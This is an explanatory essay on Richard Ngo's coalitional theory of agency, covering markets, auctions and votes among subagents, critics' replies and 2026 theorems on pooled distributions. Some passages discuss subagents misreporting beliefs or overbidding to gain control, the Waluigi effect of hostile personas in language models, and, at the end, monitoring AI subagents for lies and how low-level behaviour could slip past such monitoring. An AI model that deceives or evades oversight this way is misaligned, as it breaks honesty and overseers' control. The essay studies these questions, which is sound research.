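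The more consistent a subagent's beliefs and goals have to be, the smaller it is. It could be as small as a person's beliefs and desires about a single object, or as large as an ideology. When subagents disagree, the usual approach is to average their predictions, weighting each by its precision, a measure of confidence. Suppose one subagent predicts a temperature of 10 degrees with precision 4, and another predicts 20 degrees with precision 1. The average is (4 × 10 + 1 × 20)/5 = 12. If the second subagent wants the average to match its own estimate and can guess what the first will report, it should report 60, which raises the average to 20. It could also exaggerate its confidence. Ngo wants incentive-compatible mechanisms, which would remove the reason to misreport predictions or confidence.

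### A market for beliefs

For beliefs, Ngo proposes a prediction market modelled on logical induction (also called Garrabrant induction), with subagents as the traders and the prices as the whole agent's probabilities. If a share pays 1 when its statement is true, a subagent that gives rain a 70 per cent chance expects to gain by buying rain shares for less than 0.70. Subagents can specialise, since they don't have to trade in statements they know nothing about. They can also profit by removing contradictions. If "rain" sells for 0.60 and "no rain" for 0.50, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of 1.10, pay out 1 whether or not it rains, and keep 0.10. Such trades push the sum of the two prices towards 1.

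In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues require that no trading strategy a computer can work out efficiently earns unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Their algorithm keeps each trader to a budget, combines all the trades into one, and sets the day's prices so that this combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. They proved that many signs of good reasoning follow from this requirement. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the far digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 0.10 for large *n*, because some simple trader could eventually make a steady profit from any other price.

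Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, since it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees concern the long run. They also point out that it doesn't make decisions, which is a larger problem for Ngo. Traders in their market have a stake only in trading profits, whereas his subagents have other goals. A subagent that wants to go for a walk might sell rain shares at a loss to lower the agent's estimate of rain. Better-informed traders would eventually take all its money, but the agent might go out in the rain before then.

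### An auction for plans

Ngo thinks the same market can't choose actions, even if actions are predictions too, because wanting a plan to happen is different from expecting it to. A trader who expects a dinner party can profit by predicting any part of it, such as the shopping. But a subagent that wants the party to happen needs the invitations, shopping and cooking to fit together, so one plan has to control all of them. Active inference chooses between plans by their expected free energy, a quantity that takes account of both the agent's goals and what it would learn. Ngo says he is confused about how this works, but he suspects that picking the single best plan encourages subagents to overrate their own plans.

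He prefers an auction like the one Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer describe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). They define a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, which faces a series of decisions that each give a reward between 0 and 1. Before each decision, every bidder recommends an option and promises a reward. Its bid is the promised reward or its total wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that bidder pays its bid and collects the reward. Every bidder also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up without limit, so even a bidder that has lost everything eventually gets another chance.

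For example, two bidders might each start with wealth of 1. The first always promises 0.9, but its plans earn only 0.4. The second promises 0.6 and delivers it. The first wins the opening round, pays 0.9, receives 0.4 and has 0.5 left. It can now bid no more than 0.5, so the second bidder wins every round until the allowance rebuilds the first one's wealth.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if one option in each decision efficiently guarantees some reward, a BRIA will earn at least that much on average in the long run. It can also handle questions it has no time to work out. If it repeatedly has to choose between a guaranteed 0.6 and the value of some remote binary digit of π, it learns to take the 0.6, while an agent following standard decision theory would have to calculate the digit. Another test is useful for subagents that predict one another. One option gives 0.5, and the other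 gives 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option and 0 if it wouldn't. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always prefer the other option. A BRIA learns that the second option gives nothing whenever it takes it.

Ngo argues that rational subagents in such an auction will never bid more than the reward they expect. One reader objected that a subagent might overbid to mislead the others and benefit later. The objection seems right when a plan changes which decisions come next. A subagent might bid 0.7 for a reward of 0.6 if its plan leads to situations where no other subagent has anything useful to propose, because it could then win the later auctions with low bids, much as a company may sell below cost until its rivals close. The limit on bids restricts how long it can overbid but doesn't remove the incentive. The BRIA guarantees don't settle whether overbidding can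 be rational, because they cover the reward from each decision separately, not its effect on later decisions.

Subagents also have a reason to bid too little. A subagent that expects 0.9 gains nothing by bidding 0.9, so it will try to bid just enough to win, and if it misjudges the competition, a subagent with a worse plan wins control. A second-price auction would suit Ngo's purpose better, because the winner pays only the second-highest bid, which removes this incentive within a single round. Oesterheld and colleagues say it would work just as well in their construction and that they chose the first-price format mainly for simplicity.

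### A vote on values

In a BRIA, the reward for each decision comes from outside. Ngo's subagents may disagree about what counts as a reward, and no later observation will show who was right, so he doesn't think a prediction market can help. He suggests a voting method from *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), which covers what a person should do if they find several moral theories plausible. The paper develops the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates first trade votes and negotiate compromises. Each then casts one ballot, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the ballots.

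In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing her dinner. Of her hundred delegates, forty care only about human welfare and want pork pie, thirty care about vertebrates and want linguine with clams, ten care about all animals and want lentil curry, and twenty object only to pork. If Kira followed the theory she finds most credible, she would eat the pie. If she picked the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat the linguine, which fifty delegates accept. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it.

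To see how the bargaining works, suppose two blocs hold 60 and 40 per cent of the ballots, and each values its own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.8. If both vote for their favourites, the larger bloc's expected value is 0.6 and the smaller one's is 0.4. If both vote for the compromise, it is certain to win and each gets 0.8. Ngo expects subagents to keep finding such deals, first in pairs and then between the resulting alliances, until they form a hierarchy of coalitions.

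These deals have to be binding, however. The table gives the larger bloc's expected value first and the smaller bloc's second:

| | Smaller bloc votes for the compromise | Smaller bloc votes for its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Larger bloc votes for the compromise | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.48, 0.88 |
| Larger bloc votes for its favourite | 0.92, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.40 |

Each bloc does better by voting for its own favourite, whatever the other bloc does. The lottery is incentive-compatible for the same reason. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome, so a lone voter can't gain by naming anything but its favourite. The blocs can reach the compromise only if they can enforce an agreement, and Ngo argued against merged utility maximisers on the grounds that agents often can't. Repeated votes might help if no one would make another deal with a bloc that had broken one.

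Another weakness Ngo points out is that bargaining rewards extreme opening positions. Suppose the smaller bloc announces that, without a deal, it will vote for something that the larger bloc values at −1. The larger bloc's expected value without a deal falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it has reason to accept a compromise worth only 0.3 to it.

In Newberry and Ord's proposal, delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins, so there is no risk of picking something that almost everyone rejects. The delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they never find out. Subagents that learn from experience would notice, and a bloc with 60 per cent of the votes would then have no reason to compromise. Ngo's version therefore needs a real lottery, which will sometimes pick unpopular options.

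The lottery has two other attractions for Ngo. It avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem, which applies only to voting rules that leave nothing to chance. The theorem shows that no such rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of fairness conditions. The vote shares also form a probability distribution over outcomes, which is how active inference represents goals, so the agent can score a plan by how far its likely results diverge from the vote. Ngo doesn't specify a measure, but a common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where lower scores are better. On this measure, a plan certain to deliver the larger bloc's favourite scores ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, one certain to deliver the smaller bloc's favourite scores 0.92, and one that chooses between them by a 60:40 lottery scores 0. But once both blocs have switched to the compromise, any plan with a chance of another outcome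 has an infinite score, so a working version would need a measure that stays finite.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, suggested replacing the vote with a second market. The Jeffrey–Bolker version of decision theory can describe an agent's preferences with two probability distributions over the same events. One is ordinary probability, and Nesov calls the other "shouldness". An event's expected utility is its shouldness divided by its probability. For example, a plan with a probability of 0.2 and a shouldness of 0.3 has an expected utility of 1.5, while an alternative with the remaining 0.8 and 0.7 has 0.875. Subagents could trade shares in both quantities under the same rules.

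It is unclear when shares in shouldness should pay out. Nesov accepts that the answer is somewhat circular, because it depends on what the coalition eventually settles on, but he says logical induction already faces similar issues. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market which paid out only on proofs would price whether a statement is provable, not whether it is true. Garrabrant induction instead values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false to statements that is logically consistent with the proofs so far. One share in a statement and one in its negation are together worth 1 under each assignment, so a trader can profit from inconsistent prices even if nobody ever proves or disproves the statement.

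The same trades could keep shouldness prices consistent, but many conflicting sets of values are each internally consistent. New proofs keep narrowing the possibilities in mathematics, but values have no obvious equivalent of proofs. Without one, the prices might mostly reflect how much wealth each trader started with.

### The coalitional agency hypothesis

Ngo conjectures that his two routes lead to similar results. Under his coalitional agency hypothesis, utility maximisers who bargained in an idealised way over how to make decisions together would in many cases converge on something like this combination of market, auction and vote. The first route led to decision procedures without beliefs or goals of their own. If the hypothesis is right, the coalition has both, with the market's prices as its beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals.

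He offers no proof and calls the work vague and tentative. But he draws support from a theorem that Andrew Critch proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), about two parties with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both. Suppose Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the machine's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the machine gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. A machine that weights their interests the same way whatever colour it sees always leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27.

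Critch showed that every Pareto-optimal policy shifts its priorities in this way. The machine multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to the machine's observations. If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so her interests count nine times as much as his. If they had the same beliefs, their relative weights would never change, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's.

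Ngo interprets this as evidence that bargaining over incentive-compatible procedures leads by default to some kind of prediction market. Critch's scheme does resemble a market, since good predictors gain influence in it just as good traders gain money. But Critch assumes the parties already know each other's beliefs, and he lists incentive compatibility among the unsolved problems, because either party might misreport its beliefs or goals. Ngo needs to know what parties who might lie would agree to, but Critch's theorem only describes the bets that honest parties should make.

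Unlike Ngo's procedure, Critch's machine judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, so it doesn't need a common price. A party that predicts well gains more say over what the machine pursues. Ngo instead has a separate vote on values, and leaves open whether subagents that succeed in the market should get more votes.

### Shared parts and shards

A reader called entropizer doubted that subagents are separate enough to trade and vote like this. Subagent A might consist of components C, D and E, and subagent B of C, E and F. Entropizer thought these shared components were a more natural basis for coordination than markets or votes, but had no detailed account of how this would work. Ngo replied that he didn't mean subagents to be totally separate, since they at least have access to many of the same facts and experiences. He thought the two ideas were compatible, because subagents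 that bargain over a goal will probably settle on one that most of them can understand. His mechanisms might therefore select the shared components that subagents use to coordinate.

The result might still depend on where one draws the boundaries between subagents, because components C and E could get ballots through both A and B for an option they favour. Newberry and Ord avoid a related problem because no delegate belongs to two theories, so splitting one theory with ninety delegates into ten versions with nine each changes nothing if all ten want the same option.

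Entropizer also asked how subagents differ from shards. Shard theory describes human values as sets of heuristics shaped by past rewards and activated by particular situations. Ngo saw similarities but thought that many important subagents are far too complex for this description. He argued that anyone who wouldn't call a whole human a "contextually activated circuit" shouldn't call such a subagent one either. He allowed that the two views might differ mostly in emphasis, although his research directions were very different from those of shard theorists.

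He had been harsher a year earlier, when he complained in *ricraz's Shortform* that shard theory was not even a hypothesis. He thought it mostly restated a common assumption among machine-learning researchers, that neural networks are just collections of heuristics. He wanted to study subagents made from heuristics and smaller subagents, with those higher in the hierarchy increasingly directed towards goals. He also found this old idea in *The Society of Mind*, a 1986 book by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. On this picture, the lowest parts of a mind may be too simple to lie or bargain. They could still take part in a market, since Garrabrant induction includes very simple traders, but an incentive-compatible mechanism would have little strategic behaviour to prevent at that level.

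## Whether agents are made of subagents at every scale

Markets, auctions and votes could settle disagreements between a mind's subagents even if those subagents had no subagents of their own. A scale-free theory also requires the subagents to be agents in the same sense as the whole mind.

### Hierarchies and coalitions

By the end of 2024, Jan Kulveit had called for such a theory in *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the AI model Claude. He starts from the common pattern that companies contain departments, states contain citizens and bodies contain cells. He counts a collective as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict what it does, a test he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An ant colony plausibly counts as an agent by this test, but a random crowd doesn't.

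Kulveit wants a formalism that describes the whole and its parts as the same type of object. He rejects theories in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract isn't an agent. Ngo's simpler decision procedures, such as cake-cutting, fail this requirement, while his full combination of market, auction and vote might meet it. Kulveit also wants the formalism to represent intentions and to cover conflicts between levels, such as a company trying to make its employees more loyal. Game theory formalized conflict and cooperation, which people had understood only informally and in scattered fields, and he hopes the new formalism would do the same for nested agents. He would also like it to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

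Ngo prefers the word "coalitional" to "hierarchical". In a comment on Kulveit's post, he pointed out that a theory with three layers that each do something different is hierarchical but not scale-free. Coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions, as Western civilisation divides into countries and countries into provinces. Kulveit doesn't use "hierarchical" to mean a hierarchy of power. One of his examples is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency but far less than its members.

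A reviewer of Kulveit's post suggested a stricter test of when a group counts as one agent. Under this test, a decision shows intent if some set of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best option. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. Each player's choice can show intent, because a player who wants the results to match, and expects the other to foresee and counter a fixed choice, does best by tossing. But the pair's joint choice can't show intent, because it makes all four results equally likely. Its expected utility is the average of theirs, so the pair could do at least as well by picking the best result directly. A coalition that chooses its values by random ballot would also fail the test, unless every ballot named the same option. However, the test assumes that intent means maximising expected utility, which Ngo disputes.

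### Agents without subagents

Cole Wyeth, one of AIXI's defenders, wrote a critique in response to remarks Ngo made at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University. He objected that if every agent consists of subagents, so does every subagent, and the division never ends. Some useful agents also seem to have no subagents. A basic chess engine searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI, plans using a probability distribution for its beliefs and a separate reward signal for its goals, and it can learn many kinds of games from scratch.

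Ngo replied that the division ends at subagents with tasks so simple that they rarely need new concepts, such as recognising shapes. He is willing to call these utility maximisers with a very narrow scope. One might exist for about a second and assign a utility of 1 to picking up a cup, 0 to leaving it and −10 to knocking it over. If every attempt either picks the cup up or knocks it over, the subagent should reach for it only when the chance of knocking it over is below one in eleven.

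This answer gives up the literal claim that all agents have subagents and leaves the lower boundary of agency unclear. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports second-hand that Ngo counts a part as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning it responds strategically to its place in the wider world. A cup-grabber with a one-second horizon would hardly qualify by that standard. The same notes describe a graded alternative, based on the biologist Michael Levin's work, in which a system's parts are slightly less agentic than the system and no sharp line separates agents from other things.

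Wyeth's other main objection is that subagents stop mattering when they cooperate well. A Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms, some forming its float and others its tentacles or digestive system. Wyeth thinks it is best understood from a distance as one conventional agent. He expects optimisation to similarly turn the subagents of any highly capable agent into parts of a single machine. For coalitional agency to add anything, subagents would have to be large enough to negotiate, and their compromises would have to produce behaviour that expected utility theory doesn't predict.

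Wyeth also argued that the best machine-learning systems don't look like coalitions, and that mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few specialised parts of the network, had drawbacks that seemed to outweigh their benefits. Many leading open-weight models now use this design, which weakens the example, but their use of it gives Ngo little support because an "expert" is usually a block within one layer and nothing suggests that it has goals.

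Ngo left the biology and machine-learning examples aside because he thought their intuitions about them differed too much. He argued instead from the limits of planning. The chess engine Stockfish can safely make moves that defy all human intuition because it has calculated so far ahead. An agent that can't do this needs a check on its clever plans. One subagent may be unable to criticise a plan in the planner's own terms but still recognise that plans of this kind tend to fail. Making both subagents use a single set of concepts would risk losing that warning, much as a merged political party may ignore something one of its factions cared about.

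Ngo accepts that coalitions and AIXI-like agents become alike in the limit of perfect planning. He thinks AIXI becomes relevant only well past superintelligence, when agents can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess. Wyeth asked whether coalitions were then just a way of building something that acts approximately like an agent with separate beliefs and goals, a claim Wyeth would find plausible. Ngo said no. He thinks nobody knows what "approximately" means here, because the standard models of such agents can't learn new concepts.

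Both of Wyeth's programs work within a fixed range of possible models, so they don't refute the narrower claim that agents need subagents when they have to invent concepts. But Ngo didn't show that this claim is true. He told Wyeth that coalitional agency needed much more mathematical structure before it could be a meaningful theory, and suggested asking what arrangements bargaining subagents would converge to and under what conditions.

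Wyeth later came closer to Ngo's view after talking to him and Abram Demski and reading a thesis by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg. He became less confident that an agent inside the universe can ever have the exact truth among its hypotheses, as standard Bayesian theory assumes. He now regarded Bayesian learning as one principled way among several to combine the advice of experts. Another method lets experts have opinions on only some questions, and he saw Garrabrant induction as an extreme case of it. He still wasn't convinced that coalitional agency was the right direction.

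### Selection, stability and listening

One reader of Ngo's essay argued that evolution favours one scale, the individual organism, over the others. The parts of an animal survive or die together, so they have strong reasons to cooperate, while separate animals can succeed at each other's expense. Small human groups whose members all know each other also work differently from large ones, which need hierarchies or bureaucracy. Developers mostly train language models one at a time, on text written by humans, whom evolution shaped as individuals. The reader still expected some similarities across scales in groups that work well enough to count as agents.

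Another reader suggested that selection determines how far an agent cooperates and plans ahead. Ants in a colony are selected together, so they mostly cooperate. Companies can make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt them sooner. The reader doubted that selection could explain how millions of people cooperate on a space programme. Explaining this would require an account of how intelligent agents extend their values beyond the groups in which they evolved.

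A scale-free theory can allow for some differences between scales. The same equations could apply to cells and citizens, with a higher value for shared interests among the cells. But if differences in that value explained most of the behaviour, the shared equations would explain little. Ngo wrote in 2026 that he still thinks the principles of agency are scale-free, and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve technical work on AI alignment.

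Jeremy Gillen would judge theories of agency by whether they help engineers build safe AI, since vague theories can explain almost anything. One important requirement is that a powerful AI keep the same goals when it discovers facts and concepts its designers never considered. Gillen objected that conflict among imperfectly rational subagents is messy and depends on details, so it would be hard to prove that the whole agent's goals stay stable. Gillen acknowledged that no other theory of limited agents guarantees this stability either. Another reader asked why the goals should stay fixed if the agent changes them by a process it endorses on reflection. Gillen's objection is a reason not to build an AI as a coalition, but if minds turn out to be coalitions anyway, engineers will have to deal with the instability whichever theory they prefer.

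Vladimir Nesov thought it was unnecessarily restrictive to treat agents as coalitions. A single agent could choose to listen to others, by which he means committing to use the result of their reasoning before knowing it. The agent could then act as their coalition would want without being made of them. Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the concept of a company because individuals could sign separate contracts. A hundred employees would need 4,950 contracts to cover every pair, while one personnel policy covers them all and can itself become the object of office politics. Ngo added that deciding what counts as an individual already involves grouping parts together. Nesov answered that one still wouldn't want to say only companies have agency. Ngo's reply shows why coalitions are a useful unit of analysis, but it doesn't show that every agent has to be one.

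### Agents as probability distributions

Ngo ended his essay by asking for collaborators with strong mathematical skills. The first theorems came from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They represent goals as active inference does and treat the whole agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. If agent *i* gives outcome *o* the probability Pᵢ(*o*), its welfare from that outcome is ln Pᵢ(*o*). They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximise the log probability of text.

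A group combines its members' distributions by logarithmic pooling:

P(*o*) = (1/Z) × P₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(*o*)^βₙ,

where the weights β sum to one and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This amounts to taking Harsanyi's weighted average of the members' utilities and turning it back into probabilities. Unlike the merged maximiser in Ngo's cake example, a pooled agent spreads its probability over many outcomes, so a small change in the weights changes its behaviour only slightly.

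A member gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. With two possible outcomes, two agents who disagree can't both gain. An agent gains only if the group gives its favoured outcome more probability than the agent does, and the pooled probability lies between the two agents' probabilities. If they favour different outcomes, both lose. If they favour the same outcome, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, equal weights produce 0.786, so the less confident agent gains 0.075 and the more confident one loses 0.250.

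With three outcomes, both can gain. For example, two agents might largely agree on outcome A but disagree about which of the others is less likely:

| Distribution | A | B | C | Expected welfare of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 | −0.386 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.900 | 0.030 | 0.070 | −0.386 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 | −0.381 |
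| Simple average | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.403 |

The logarithmic pool shifts probability from outcomes on which the members disagree to the one they all favour. The proof by Lee and colleagues uses this effect. Each agent gives nearly all its probability to a shared outcome, a little to a private one and almost none to the others' private outcomes. For two agents with probabilities (0.899, 0.1, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.1), pooling raises each agent's welfare from −0.333 to −0.204.

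These gains come partly from how the theory measures welfare. Agent 1 in the table would score highest, at −0.105, if A were certain, so it could raise its score without a partner by becoming more confident. The theorems also take each member's distribution as given, which leaves out the incentive to lie that motivated much of Ngo's essay.

### Averages and random ballots

Lee and colleagues proved that linear pooling, a weighted average of the members' probabilities, can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Averaging different distributions produces a more spread-out one, and on this measure a member can gain only if the group's distribution is less spread out than its own. They compare linear pooling to random dictatorship, because picking a member at random and letting it decide can produce the same distribution.

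Ngo's proposed vote on values also picks a ballot at random, but his voters can bargain first. Suppose one voter assigns a probability of 0.45 to its favourite, 0.45 to a compromise and 0.10 to the other voter's favourite, and the other voter does the same. Each has an expected welfare of −0.949 under its own distribution. A lottery between their distributions lowers this to −1.212, as the theorem predicts. If they agree to both vote for the compromise, each gets −0.799, so both gain. The theorem therefore applies to random ballots only when voters can't make binding deals. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights gives each of them −1.163, which is worse than the deal.

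### Moving between scales

Logarithmic pooling meets Kulveit's requirement that the whole and its parts be the same type of object, since pooling distributions produces another distribution. It is also consistent across scales. If a member splits into subagents that divide its weight among themselves, and their pooled distribution equals the member's original one, the group's distribution doesn't change.

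However, an agent can benefit from joining a group while its subagents lose. Agent 1 in the table gained by joining Agent 2. One can split Agent 1 into two equally weighted subagents with probabilities of (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) and about (0.414, 0.495, 0.091). The group's distribution stays the same and Agent 1 still gains, but the first subagent's welfare falls from −0.06 to −0.50 and the second's from −0.93 to −0.94. Lee and colleagues proved that such cases exist and suggest that a person may benefit from joining a productive team while their desire for sleep loses out. They leave open when everyone can gain at several scales at once.

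They also proved that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be divided into any number of different subagents. One can even choose some of the subagents arbitrarily and calculate the rest to make up the difference. For instance, an agent with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is the equal pool of an indifferent subagent and one with (0.658, 0.237, 0.105). This answers Wyeth's worry about endless division, since the mathematics allows the division to continue forever. But it doesn't help Ngo much, because being able to divide an agent is no evidence that it contains those subagents. Requiring every subagent to gain would rule out many divisions.

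### Luigi and Waluigi

Some users of language models report that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out hostile behaviour. They call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Lee and colleagues treat the model as a pool of personas and ask how increasing the weight of Luigi, a benevolent persona, affects the others.

Suppose there are two outcomes, kind and hostile. Luigi gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, Waluigi gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and an indifferent persona gives each 0.5. With weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the model is kind about 57 per cent of the time. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.4 but the model's behaviour must stay the same, Waluigi's weight has to rise to 0.2 and the indifferent persona's has to fall to 0.4. If Waluigi's weight stays at 0.1 and the indifferent persona's falls to 0.5, the model becomes kind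 about 60 per cent of the time.

The general theorem covers small changes in the weights. It assumes that the model's overall behaviour moves less than Luigi's extra weight alone would move it. Personas opposed to Luigi must then gain weight, unless personas that agree with him lose enough to cancel the effect of his gain. Lee and colleagues also state a simpler case in which Waluigi is the only opposed persona and no friendly or neutral persona loses weight. These conditions can't all hold. The weights sum to one, so Luigi's extra weight would have to come from Waluigi, and that would move the model's behaviour too far. The general theorem still holds, but it assumes that behaviour stays nearly fixed, and developers usually train a model to change its behaviour.

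Another theorem shows that, to a first approximation, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, given the same small limit on how far the model may change. Lee and colleagues warn that they haven't identified a mechanism in any particular model. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" name components of a probability distribution, which need not correspond to a circuit or persona in a trained network.

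### Searching for subagents in AI systems

Ngo had named the Waluigi effect as something a successful theory should explain. He also wants the theory to solve the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between $5 and $10 while reasoning about its own program. If the agent proves that it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true simply because its condition is false, and this may lead the agent to take the $5. In Ngo's version, a separate subagent works out the value of each choice, and the solution depends on how the two subagents reason about each other.

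If researchers had such a theory, Ngo suggests, they could search a neural network's weights and activations for the patterns of interaction that the theory predicts among subagents. Others have similarly searched for a network's beliefs by looking for internal signals that obey the laws of probability. Researchers would then map the behaviour associated with each subagent. Ngo imagines that the most active high-level subagents might predict 80 per cent of the variation in an AI's choices, and the subagents within them 80 per cent of the rest, for a total of 96 per cent. Developers could also monitor the subagents' activity for lies and anomalies.

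The search would need a way to choose among the many divisions that the 2026 theorems allow. One reader pointed Ngo to a possible method from theoretical biology that uses measurements over time to detect individuals, including nested ones, instead of assuming where their boundaries lie. Another expected current networks to be too messy to have neat subagents. A third replied that if AI systems develop this structure as they become more powerful, traces of it should already be visible in today's language models.

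Ngo doesn't expect monitoring to be fully reliable, because low-level subagents could combine to produce behaviour that people wouldn't expect from the high-level map. However, he thinks even AIs much more intelligent than humans would find it hard to arrange this deliberately.
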